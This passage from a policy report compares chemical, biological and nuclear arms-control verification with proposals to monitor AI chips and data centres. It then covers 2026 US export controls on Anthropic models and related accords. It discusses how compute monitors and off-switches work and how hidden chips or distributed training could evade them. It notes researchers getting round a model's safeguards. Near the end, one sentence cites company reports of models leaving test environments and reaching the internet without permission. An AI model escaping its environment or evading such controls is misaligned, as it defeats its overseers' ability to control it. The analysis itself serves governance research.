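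The convention also restricts trade with countries outside it, which gave companies that might have fought inspection a commercial reason to accept it. When the US Senate debated ratification in 1997, American manufacturers estimated that staying out could cost them up to $600 million a year in exports, and they lobbied for the treaty.

### Challenge inspections and managed access

Any member that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection, which may cover any site, declared or not. The accused country cannot refuse. Only the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection, by a three-quarters majority vote within 12 hours.

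In 1984 the United States proposed inspections anywhere at short notice. By 1991 it was worried about its own secret military sites and wanted more protection for them. The compromise was managed access, or inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to the treaty. The host may cover equipment, switch off screens and remove papers. It may let inspectors pick a set number of rooms at random instead of seeing them all. If it keeps them out of a place, it must make every reasonable effort to answer their question another way. The IAEA's Additional Protocol later adopted the same idea.

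The host can also wait up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country before letting them into the site. That is long enough to move papers and small equipment, but probably not to remove every chemical trace from a production plant.

No country has ever requested a challenge inspection. A country that did so might have to reveal how it got its information, and it would look foolish if inspectors found nothing. The accused country could also retaliate by demanding an inspection in return. Governments have usually preferred to ask questions in private, and the longer they go without requesting an inspection, the more hostile the first request will seem.

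### Syria's false declaration

Syria joined the convention in September 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Eliminating these chemicals is probably the OPCW's greatest achievement. International teams removed them during a civil war, and by January 2016 the OPCW had verified their destruction.

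But Syria's declaration was incomplete. Inspectors found traces of chemicals it had not reported, and Syria repeatedly amended its account without resolving the contradictions. Investigators also concluded that Syrian forces had used sarin and chlorine after the country joined. As with North Korea's plutonium, samples could show that a declaration was false but not how much it left out.

In 2021 members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons suspended Syria's voting rights. Stronger penalties failed in the UN Security Council, where Russia supported Syria (Wasil, 2024, *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*).

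Inspectors had suspected the Syrian government for a decade, but they learned much more only after it fell in December 2024 and its successor let them look for what was missing. By July 2025 the head of the OPCW had "no doubt" that the old government had tried to mislead them (OPCW, 2025). Inspectors went on to visit more than 20 places and collect over 6,000 documents. In March 2026 the Security Council heard that at least two of the places may have belonged in the declaration, according to Rev's transcript, *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026). By then, war in the region had halted further visits.

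### A biological ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of germs and toxins for which a country has no peaceful justification. A member that suspects another of a breach can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council. Only Russia has complained to the Council. It accused the United States and Ukraine in 2022, and the Council voted against an investigation. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) contrasts the convention's reliance on members' own reports with the powers of the IAEA and the OPCW.

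The negotiators knowingly left inspection out of the ban on biological weapons. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969, partly because it thought they had little military use, and the Soviet Union would not accept foreign inspectors. A ban without inspection seemed to have few drawbacks.

Biology is also harder to inspect than nuclear material. Inspectors can compare how much plutonium enters a facility with how much leaves. Bacteria multiply, so someone can take a drop from a declared laboratory without leaving a measurable gap and grow a large stock from it elsewhere. The same tanks can be used to make vaccines or weapons, and many dangerous microbes occur in nature, so a positive sample can have an innocent explanation.

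### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official texts. Around the time it ratified the treaty, it greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that also made civilian medicines. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people at its height.

In April 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores, and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected the truth but could not prove it, and some Western scientists found the meat story plausible. The West did not learn how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was until Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

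American and British teams visited several Biopreparat sites in 1991 and saw equipment their hosts could not convincingly explain. But they knew where to go because of Pasechnik. Russia agreed to further visits in 1992, including to military laboratories, but the arrangement broke down before Western teams saw any of those laboratories. The American government still accuses Russia of having an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

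### The protocol of 2001

From 1995 to 2001, members negotiated a protocol that would have added inspection to the convention. The draft, about 200 pages long, would have required countries to declare their biodefence work, high-security laboratories and certain vaccine plants. A new organisation would have visited randomly chosen declared sites, asked for explanations of doubtful declarations, and investigated accusations. Managed access would have applied throughout.

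In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol and said that redrafting could not fix it. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would not catch cheats, because a government could work at an undeclared site or clean up before a visit. He also argued that visits to honest sites could expose the commercial secrets of drug companies and weaknesses in American defences against germ attack. These objections can both be true if most visits go to honest laboratories and the cheating happens elsewhere.

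American drug makers, unlike chemical manufacturers, had strongly resisted random visits. A single sample of a company's production strain could give a competitor the results of years of work.

Supporters, including European governments and many arms-control scientists, replied that no inspection system catches every cheat. They argued that governments could check declarations against intelligence, and that the risk of a visit would make it harder to hide weapons work in a declared laboratory. They thought managed access protected firms well enough. Some also complained that American negotiators were criticising weaknesses in the visits that they had introduced themselves.

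Both sides had evidence. In 1995 UN inspectors found that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium for bacteria, far more than its hospitals needed, and could not account for 17 tonnes of it. Iraq then admitted that it had produced biological weapons. Accounting can therefore work for supplies even where it fails for microbes, although those inspectors had far stronger powers than the protocol offered. On the other side, the New York Times reported in September 2001 that the Pentagon had secretly built a small germ plant in Nevada from commercially available equipment, apparently without raising suspicion. The report also led critics to think that the United States wanted to keep such projects away from inspectors.

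Members resumed discussing verification in a working group set up in 2022. Every decision needs consensus, and in December 2024 members failed to agree on a package of new measures. The group is supposed to finish before the next review conference, due by 2027. In September 2025 President Trump promised an American effort to enforce the convention using AI. The convention still has no inspectors, and only about half of its members file the yearly reports meant to build confidence.

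### Which technologies are hardest to control

Vaynman and Volpe's 2023 theory offers an explanation for these different results, based on the trade-off between transparency and security. If a technology's military and civilian uses look alike, governments need more inspection to detect cheating. But inspection reveals more secrets unrelated to the treaty if armed forces or industries use the technology widely. Agreements should therefore be hardest to reach where both conditions hold, which Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone".

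| Technology | Uses easy to tell apart? | Widely used in armed forces? | Widely used in the economy? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range rockets, 1944–70 | No | No | No | Talks on a freeze failed |
| Long-range rockets, from 1970 | Yes | No | No | SALT I and later treaties |
| Nuclear | No | No | No | NPT with inspections |
| Chemical | No | No | Yes | Convention with inspections |
| Biological, from 1953 | No | No | Yes | Convention without inspections |

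Missiles fit the argument best. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for spacecraft and nuclear weapons. The United States would not agree to a freeze without inspections, which the Soviet Union refused. Later in the decade military missiles moved into silos, while space rockets grew larger and stayed on open pads. By the time of the SALT talks, the United States no longer asked for inspectors. Better satellites also helped, but a 1971 intelligence report that Vaynman and Volpe cite emphasised the differences between the rockets themselves.

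The last two rows of the table fit the theory badly. Chemical and biological technology have identical scores, yet Vaynman and Volpe put only biology in the dead zone. They group chemistry with nuclear technology because chemical weapons have a narrow military role, but they say the same of biological weapons, so the theory cannot explain why the chemical weapons convention has inspectors and the biological one does not. The size of a weapons effort may explain more of the difference. A useful stock of chemical weapons takes tonnes of material and a plant to make it, while a biological one can start from a vial. The chemical and biological industries also wanted different things from their governments.

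Vaynman and Volpe argue that states accept nuclear inspections because the inspections reveal little about the rest of their forces. But that does not reassure a country like Iran, which fears an attack on the nuclear sites themselves.

Vaynman and Volpe's wider test covers 29 cases, and they find strong support for their theory in most of them. But they scored the cases themselves, and governments may have had little interest in limiting some of the technologies anyway. Partly for that reason, the test excludes cryptography and other technologies that are not weapons.

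Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone too. For technologies in this zone, they suggest regulating what governments do instead of what they possess. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 did this by banning the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but not their manufacture. Such a rule is easier to check, but other governments can respond only after someone has broken it, and by then a contagious disease may already have spread.

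## Monitoring AI chips and data centres

An AI system is software that its developers can copy in minutes and send abroad without going through customs, so inspectors could not count it as they count nuclear fuel assemblies. Most proposals for verifying limits on AI therefore focus on compute, the processing power needed to train and run AI systems.

### Why compute

Developers train an AI system by feeding it data and adjusting its model weights, which are billions of numbers, until its answers improve. They also need algorithms and chips. Data and algorithms are information, which American officials could not contain even when it came from only a few cryptographers. Advanced chips are physical objects, and a leading developer needs thousands of them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts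 the price of 16 H100s, Nvidia chips widely used for AI, at about $500,000.

Very few firms can make advanced AI chips, which creates a narrower chokepoint than nuclear supply ever had. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, and that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory used with them. ASML of the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits.

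### Chips compared with fissile material

| | Fissile material | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Gives off radiation; processing it leaves traceable particles | None of their own; a large data centre shows up through its power use and cooling equipment |
| Supply | Many countries have uranium, and about 20 have worked on centrifuges | A handful of firms |
| Lifetime | Plutonium-239 takes 24,000 years to lose half its atoms | A few years before newer chips make them uncompetitive |
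| Civilian numbers | About 1,400 sites under IAEA inspection | About 20 million chips, mostly in company hands |
| Dangerous amount | Nearly fixed by physics | Unknown, and falling as algorithms improve |

Chips are easier than uranium to control at the factory but harder to find afterwards. Baker sees no obvious AI equivalent of environmental sampling.

Chips become outdated quickly, which helps inspectors. Plutonium hidden in 1990 would still make a bomb today, while a hidden stock of chips falls further behind the best ones every year. But old chips don't get slower, and better algorithms let their owners do more with them.

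### How a threshold loses its force

A treaty could require permission for any training run above a set number of operations. Take a limit of 10²⁶ and a chip that can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly an H100. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume 40 per cent use. In 90 days, or 7.78 million seconds, one chip performs

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.78 million ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ operations

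A run of 10²⁶ operations therefore needs about 32,000 chips. They would cost about $1 billion and draw roughly 32 megawatts (MW). Outsiders have a good chance of noticing a data centre of that size.

If algorithms improve threefold a year, a developer can get the same result two years later with a ninth of the compute, or about 3,600 chips running for 90 days. The limit of 10²⁶ would not apply to this run. A developer willing to wait a year would need only about 900 chips.

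The threefold rate is close to the best-known estimate. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a wide 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The last column of the table uses 10,000 chips because satellite detection becomes unreliable below about that number.

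| Rate of improvement | Chips needed after two years | Time until the run needs fewer than 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed halves every 14 months | 9,800 | 24 months |
| Compute needed falls threefold a year | 3,600 | 13 months |
| Compute needed halves every 5 months | 1,150 | 8 months |

The uncertainty is larger than this range. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that most of the measured gains appear only at large scale and that small models have improved much more slowly. If so, progress helps a small secret project less than the table suggests. But developers can now improve a system's answers by giving it more compute while it is in use, which a limit on training compute does not count. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists this as one of four known loopholes in such limits.

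Governments could lower the limit every year to keep up, but each cut would bring in more sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 MW, about what 10,000 H100s need. The IAEA inspects at least that many sites. The same estimate gives 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW, at least twice as many sites as the OPCW has to cover.

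### The draft treaty of November 2025

Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that AI much more capable than people would probably cause human extinction. Their draft treaty would stop development of such AI until someone can show how to do it safely. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the limit in the example. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither.

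At the speed of the example chip, 320 chips could reach the banned level of 10²⁴ operations in 90 days. Satellites could not be relied on to find so few chips, so the draft treaty tries to control nearly every chip. It forbids anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. Sixteen such chips would need about five years to reach the banned level. But they would reach 10²² operations in 18 days, so the rule on approval would rely largely on honesty for small runs.

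The ban would cover new systems that take less compute to train than some existing ones. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. They chose a low limit because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system needs, and they expect later algorithms to get more out of the same amount. Among the proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four set a limit, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference. By comparison, critics of the IAEA's significant quantity differed from the agency by only a few kilograms.

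The United States and China would lead the coalition through an executive council, and each could check the other with its own intelligence services. The draft also restricts research that could lead to more capable systems or make the treaty harder to verify. These restrictions are probably its weakest part, because enforcing them means using interviews and whistleblowers to police ideas in a field where most researchers work for private employers and universities. But without them, AI development would eventually need so little compute that the limits on chips would no longer work.

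Scher and colleagues admit that their plan would give up useful technology and the American lead, impose costs on industry, and risk leaking secrets through inspections. They also say the political will for it does not exist.

### How the monitoring would work

Monitors would have to track new chips from the factory, find the chips that already exist, and check what the known ones are doing. Ansari, a computer engineer at the University of Chester, rates 20 possible mechanisms by how close they are to use. The main ones are:

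| Mechanism | What it does | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Inspectors visit data centres and chip factories | Usable now |
| Power monitoring | Meters and heat images reveal large clusters | Usable now, but cannot identify AI work alone |
| Cloud providers' records | Billing data show who used how many chips | Usable now |
| Chip registry | Each chip has an identity, recorded from factory to scrapping | Near-term |
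| Location checks | A chip answers signals from servers at known places | Near-term in software |
| On-chip metering | The chip counts its own operations | Needs research and development |
| Proof of training | Records let inspectors confirm how a developer trained a system | Needs research and development |
| Remote off-switch | The chip stops without a renewed licence | Needs research and development |
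| Joint approval | A large run starts only when several governments sign electronically | Speculative |

Inspectors could check a chip registry much as American and Russian inspectors checked missile serial numbers. If 1 per cent of the chips listed at a data centre were missing or fake, a random check of 300 would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). That chance hardly depends on the size of the data centre, so counting chips should be much easier than measuring plutonium in pipes.

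Location checks depend on the speed of light. A signal cannot travel more than 1,500 km and back in 10 milliseconds, so a chip that answers a server within that time must be within 1,500 km of it. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

Establishing what a chip is doing is much harder. Training differs from other work in its power use and network traffic, and software has recognised it with 95 per cent accuracy when the operator cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested such software against an operator who disguises the work. H100 chips already count their operations, but the counters are meant for debugging and an owner could interfere with them. Engineers have proposed a separate processor in a sealed case that would monitor everything entering and leaving the chip, and would destroy its secret keys if someone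 broke into the case.

In a proof of training, chips would save copies of the model weights at intervals and record a digital fingerprint of each. Inspectors could then rerun short stretches of the training on computers both sides trust and check whether the results match. Zero-knowledge proofs would reveal less, but they need too much computation for training runs of this size.

Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least developed. He cites an estimate that secure on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough data centres to have the new chips. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the example run would need fewer than 80 chips after even the shorter total of five and a half years. Nobody can project the rate that far with confidence, but the delay is clearly long compared with the pace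 of the technology. The draft treaty would therefore begin with inspectors who have continuous access to data centres. Ansari also argues that chips need not be tamper-proof if inspectors can detect attempts to tamper with them, which is the standard the IAEA sets for its seals.

### Finding the chips that already exist

Koopmanschap and Barten think that hidden chips will be the first thing to defeat verification. They use figures from the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to an owner. Much of the rest is probably traceable too, but around a million chips might remain unaccounted for, enough for about thirty runs like the one in the example. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. The large data centres that Epoch had identified held only 15 per cent of the total.

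Satellite images can identify a data centre mainly by its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s needs large cooling towers or chillers, which are unusual for a building of its size. At 1,000 chips, the equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's. A computer program classifying satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this is a single study and that intelligence agencies may do better. They also think a government might be able to hide even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

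Intelligence services and whistleblowers would therefore matter as much as they have in finding secret nuclear plants. A large project needs engineers, electricians and suppliers, and any of them might talk. The draft treaty also provides for challenge inspections, but no government has ever requested one under the chemical weapons treaty. The task is easier than the nuclear one in one respect. If monitors follow every new chip from the factory, the hidden stock cannot grow, so they need to find it only once.

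### What has changed since Baker's comparison

Baker's 2023 report, written mainly while he was a contractor for OpenAI, was the first detailed comparison of nuclear and AI verification. He concluded that the foreseeable difficulties of verifying AI could be reduced to a level that nuclear inspectors had already managed. Almost every state had disclosed its civilian nuclear plants, and the superpowers had even disclosed their missile bases, so governments might also agree to disclose data centres. He roughly estimated that the direct cost of AI inspections would be no more than that of nuclear ones.

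He was optimistic on two conditions. Engineers would have to develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing their owners' secrets, and governments would have to set up a limited inspection system that they could expand later. The strongest nuclear inspection systems grew from weaker ones in this way. He also assumed that the rules would cover only very large training runs and that nobody could get round them by using ordinary chips.

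Since then researchers have written treaty texts, proposed limits and rated individual mechanisms, but neither condition has been met. Ansari's survey finds that secure metering still has no working prototype, and that the European Union, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' own figures for training compute, with no independent technical means of checking them. More efficient algorithms have also weakened Baker's assumption that only large training runs need monitoring.

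Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, takes a narrower approach. She assessed 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states and looked for an AI equivalent of each. Her article discusses three in detail:

- The agency's database of news, scientific papers and other public sources has high feasibility as a model. Independent researchers could build one for AI without anyone's consent.
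- Voluntary reporting has medium feasibility. AI companies already publish descriptions of their systems and could add incident reports and details of outside audits.
- A full inventory of the hardware in each data centre has low feasibility, because no international body has the power to demand one.

Krawec rates each tool by how soon it could be adopted, not by how much it would reveal. A public database might identify a new data centre but could not confirm how many chips are inside. She rates a chip inventory lowest, although inventories are the basis of nuclear accounting. The obstacle is political, since counting chips requires no new technology.

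### Objections and replies

Hatz reviewed 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that most authors warn against copying a nuclear institution directly. She argues that the comparison is still useful, because there are lessons even in nuclear policies that would fail for AI, and because the radical plans of 1946 make it easier to discuss ambitious ones now. These are good reasons to study nuclear controls, but they do not resolve the practical objections to monitoring compute.

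The Foreign Affairs essay on the nuclear analogy, which Minval published in Russian translation, points out that nuclear technology has relatively few uses, while AI is spreading into almost every industry. Supporters of monitoring reply that inspectors would watch only large clusters, so most users would never meet an inspector. This works as long as the danger comes from large clusters. Even in those clusters, the same chips train new systems and serve customers, so inspectors would have to distinguish the two uses inside private data centres that hold trade secrets.

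Developers may also train systems at small sites or spread the work across many sites. According to Ansari, start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights on computers on different continents linked by ordinary internet connections. The most capable systems are much larger. Spreading a training run does not reduce the number of chips it needs, so a complete registry would still include them. The weak point is unregistered hardware, such as consumer graphics cards, which Koopmanschap and Barten leave out of their analysis.

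Copied weights are a harder problem because stolen or published weights, unlike lost plutonium, can be copied any number of times. Gibbons quotes two experts who find nothing comparable in the nuclear world to the public release of a powerful model. Chip controls would still limit how many copies someone could run at once and how far they could improve the system. The draft treaty adds a lower limit of 10²³ operations for further training of an existing model. Sixteen unmonitored chips could reach that limit in about six months, so chip controls are no substitute for protecting the weights. They also could not recall models that anyone can already download.

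The burdens would be unequal. An agreement led by the countries that make or own most of the chips could leave everyone else dependent on them, and Hatz notes that critics say the same of the nuclear order. A remote off-switch would make this worse by giving whoever controls it power over other countries' economies. In return, supporters propose to share the benefits of AI, as the NPT promised to share peaceful nuclear technology, and the draft treaty offers members security and access to computing for permitted uses. The NPT shows that states will accept unequal rules, but most of the members that agreed to forgo nuclear weapons did not want them, whereas nearly every government wants AI.

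No event has alarmed governments about AI the way Hiroshima alarmed them about the bomb. The Foreign Affairs essay mentions recent reports from AI companies that their models had left test environments and reached the internet without permission. It argues that these incidents are unlikely to produce lasting political pressure, since they have done no large-scale harm, but that the world cannot wait for a disaster. Shared alarm was not enough to save the Baruch Plan, and the NPT came more than twenty years after Hiroshima. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, recommends doing the technical work now, even if a political opening seems unlikely. Inspection rules changed quickly after Iraq's secret programme came to light, but governments already had an agency with trained inspectors and some unused powers.

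An international inspectorate would also depend on what each government can require of its own companies. In the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks.

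## Government control and secrecy applied to AI companies

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export-control law against Anthropic, a leading American AI developer. This was the clearest test so far of what a government can demand of an AI company at home. On 9 June Anthropic had released two versions of the same model. It sold Fable 5 to the general public, with safeguards meant to block dangerous requests, especially those about attacking computer systems. It released Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners who use it to defend such systems.

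At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The requirement applied worldwide, including to foreigners in the United States and on Anthropic's staff. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were needed, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report.

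Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Within hours, it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its business customers would have faced the same difficulty. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that a firm with Fable built into its software might also have had to stop foreign employees and contractors from using it indirectly.

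### The disputed danger

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way round Fable's safeguards. Rozenshtein (2026) reports both sides' accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the technique could make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the technique had revealed a few minor software flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find.

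Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the only attack demonstration in Amazon's report. It also said the Commerce Department's own testing centre, CAISI, had judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. But Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, and Britain's government testing institute had reported weaknesses in the safeguards on the day of release, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

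Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that he also confirmed that no other department had reviewed the order. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications and might have questioned the evidence, but the bureau does not need their approval for a letter to one company.

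### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company without public rule-making. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies the two legal grounds given in the letter. One is a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a power to control items that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the worry about foreign intelligence services had some factual basis, but finds no precedent for applying the military intelligence rule to all foreigners.

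It was also unclear whether Anthropic had exported anything. When someone abroad types a question and reads the answer, the model weights stay on servers the company controls. The export bureau had issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software, without a transfer of the underlying technology, is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the bureau lacked this power. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might have wanted to control:

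| Object of control | Whom it would affect | How well the law fits |
|---|---|---|
| The model weights | Foreign staff who handle them, and anyone who receives a copy | Best, since the weights are the technology itself |
| Dangerous answers, such as help with a cyberattack | Foreign users who obtain them | Arguable, if the answer is information needed to make or use a controlled item |
| All access to the running model | Every foreign user | Worst, given the bureau's earlier opinions |

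The government's best argument for controlling access is that users can distil a model by sending it a huge number of questions and training their own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* counters that an engineer can sometimes reconstruct an ordinary program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the rules do not count giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

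On 23 June an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later, which left a judge little to decide. The government had similarly avoided final rulings when it dropped its case against The Progressive and when it relaxed its rules on encryption.

### Selective release and return to service

In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of "trusted partners" and their foreign employees without a licence. The list covered more than 100 American companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The letter did not mention Fable 5. For a few days, selected American institutions could therefore use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, while the public could not use the safer Fable 5. This makes sense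 if the aim was to help people who defend important computer systems, but it also meant officials were choosing which companies got the best tool.

On the same day, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The government had asked for this limit but had not issued an export order.

Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days offline. Anthropic had added a filter that it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company had promised to look for security risks and fix them, work with the government on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed,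 the German broadcaster DW reports.

The order took effect so quickly because Anthropic controlled every running copy of the model. If it had published the weights, people around the world could have kept using their own copies, and a letter to the company would have achieved very little. Such orders therefore work best against developers that keep their models closed. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that export controls cannot stop advanced AI from spreading, and that the United States would do better to regulate it at home. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticises the policy's unpredictability, which it considers bad for investors and no help to security.

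### Reactions abroad

The European Commission said that emergency measures must not discriminate against partners, and that the episode showed why Europe needed more technology of its own. Antena 3's *Politicienii europeni, după blocarea accesului la Anthropic*, a Romanian summary, reported that politicians in France, Britain and the Netherlands said much the same. In India, *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable* (Kohli, 2026) drew the same conclusion from the overnight loss of a tool that businesses relied on.

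Théodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, disagrees in *The Anthropic episode*. He argues that the order was not a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe, though it may have been either a legitimate or a disproportionate response to a security concern. Americans lost access too, which is consistent with his view. The list of 26 June is harder to reconcile with it, because it restored the model to American institutions first and left allies waiting.

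India built its own reactors after Canada cut off nuclear cooperation, and some European researchers want a similar response now. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for joint investment in models, chips and energy-efficient computing on the scale of Airbus. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete with models like Fable and should secure access through contracts backed by credible trade threats. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports both views and quotes a researcher who says Europe lacks the data centres and electricity. Foreign customers can also download an open model, a cheaper option that India did not have. Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese developer, was one of the models that reproduced the Amazon demonstration in Anthropic's tests.

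### Voluntary testing and the White House Accord

Ten days before the order, President Trump had set up a voluntary testing scheme for new models by executive order. Developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release and agree with officials which trusted partners should get it early. Anthropic had already let American and British government testers examine Fable's safeguards before the launch. CEPA, a Washington think tank, complained that the government had reviewed and cleared the model and then shut it off. "Cleared" is probably too strong, since testers in a voluntary scheme have no power to approve or forbid a release. But a company gains less from such tests if passing them does not protect it from an order three days later.

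A congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next company come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not come forward. The Atomic Energy Commission had similar power over private centrifuge firms in the 1960s.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is softer still. Trump and six executives, from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, signed the one-page document on 29 September. The executives promised internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to receive the reports. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes a line that allows for making these steps law later.

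Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government appoints no auditor and the text sets no common method of testing. Companies can therefore choose their own auditors and agree on what those auditors will examine. A nuclear plant operator cannot choose its IAEA inspectors, although a state can reject individual ones.

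On 4 October Trump also announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials to coordinate federal policy. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the force will report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, which means by early February 2027.

State laws are narrower but binding. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. Its legislature dropped a requirement for independent audits before passing the law. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

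### Talks between the United States and China

In September 2026 Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to start an official dialogue on advanced AI, which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders would advance the dialogue at their meeting in Shenzhen the following week. He expected the countries to exchange methods for testing models before release and for keeping people in command of them. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the countries had also agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents.

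The alert channel resembles the crisis centres that the United States and Russia still run even though no treaty limits their weapons. It could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. It does not limit what companies in the two participating countries may build. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add restrictions because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

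### The case for and against a government-run project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AI as capable as people. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the government would eventually run such a project. He thought no start-up could protect a technology this important from foreign spies.

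A single project could guard its work as the weapons laboratories do, and American companies would no longer have to race one another to release new models. It could also pay for safety work that no customer would buy. The staff of a government laboratory would know a model from the start, whereas in June officials had to judge one they did not own within days of its release, partly on evidence from an investor in its developer.

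*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a US government project to build superintelligence would alarm China, which might speed up its own work or sabotage the American effort. This fear is reasonable, since Stalin responded to Hiroshima with a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb. A government that owned the most capable AI would also hold great power at home, and nobody outside it would be well placed to check that power. The Atomic Energy Commission supervised its own plants badly, even though the danger there was limited to radioactive waste.

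Taking over the AI industry would also be much harder than it was to keep the nuclear plants in 1946:

| | American bomb project in the 1940s | American AI industry in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | The government | Businesses and the public, in many countries |
| Money | The government | Mostly private investors and customers |
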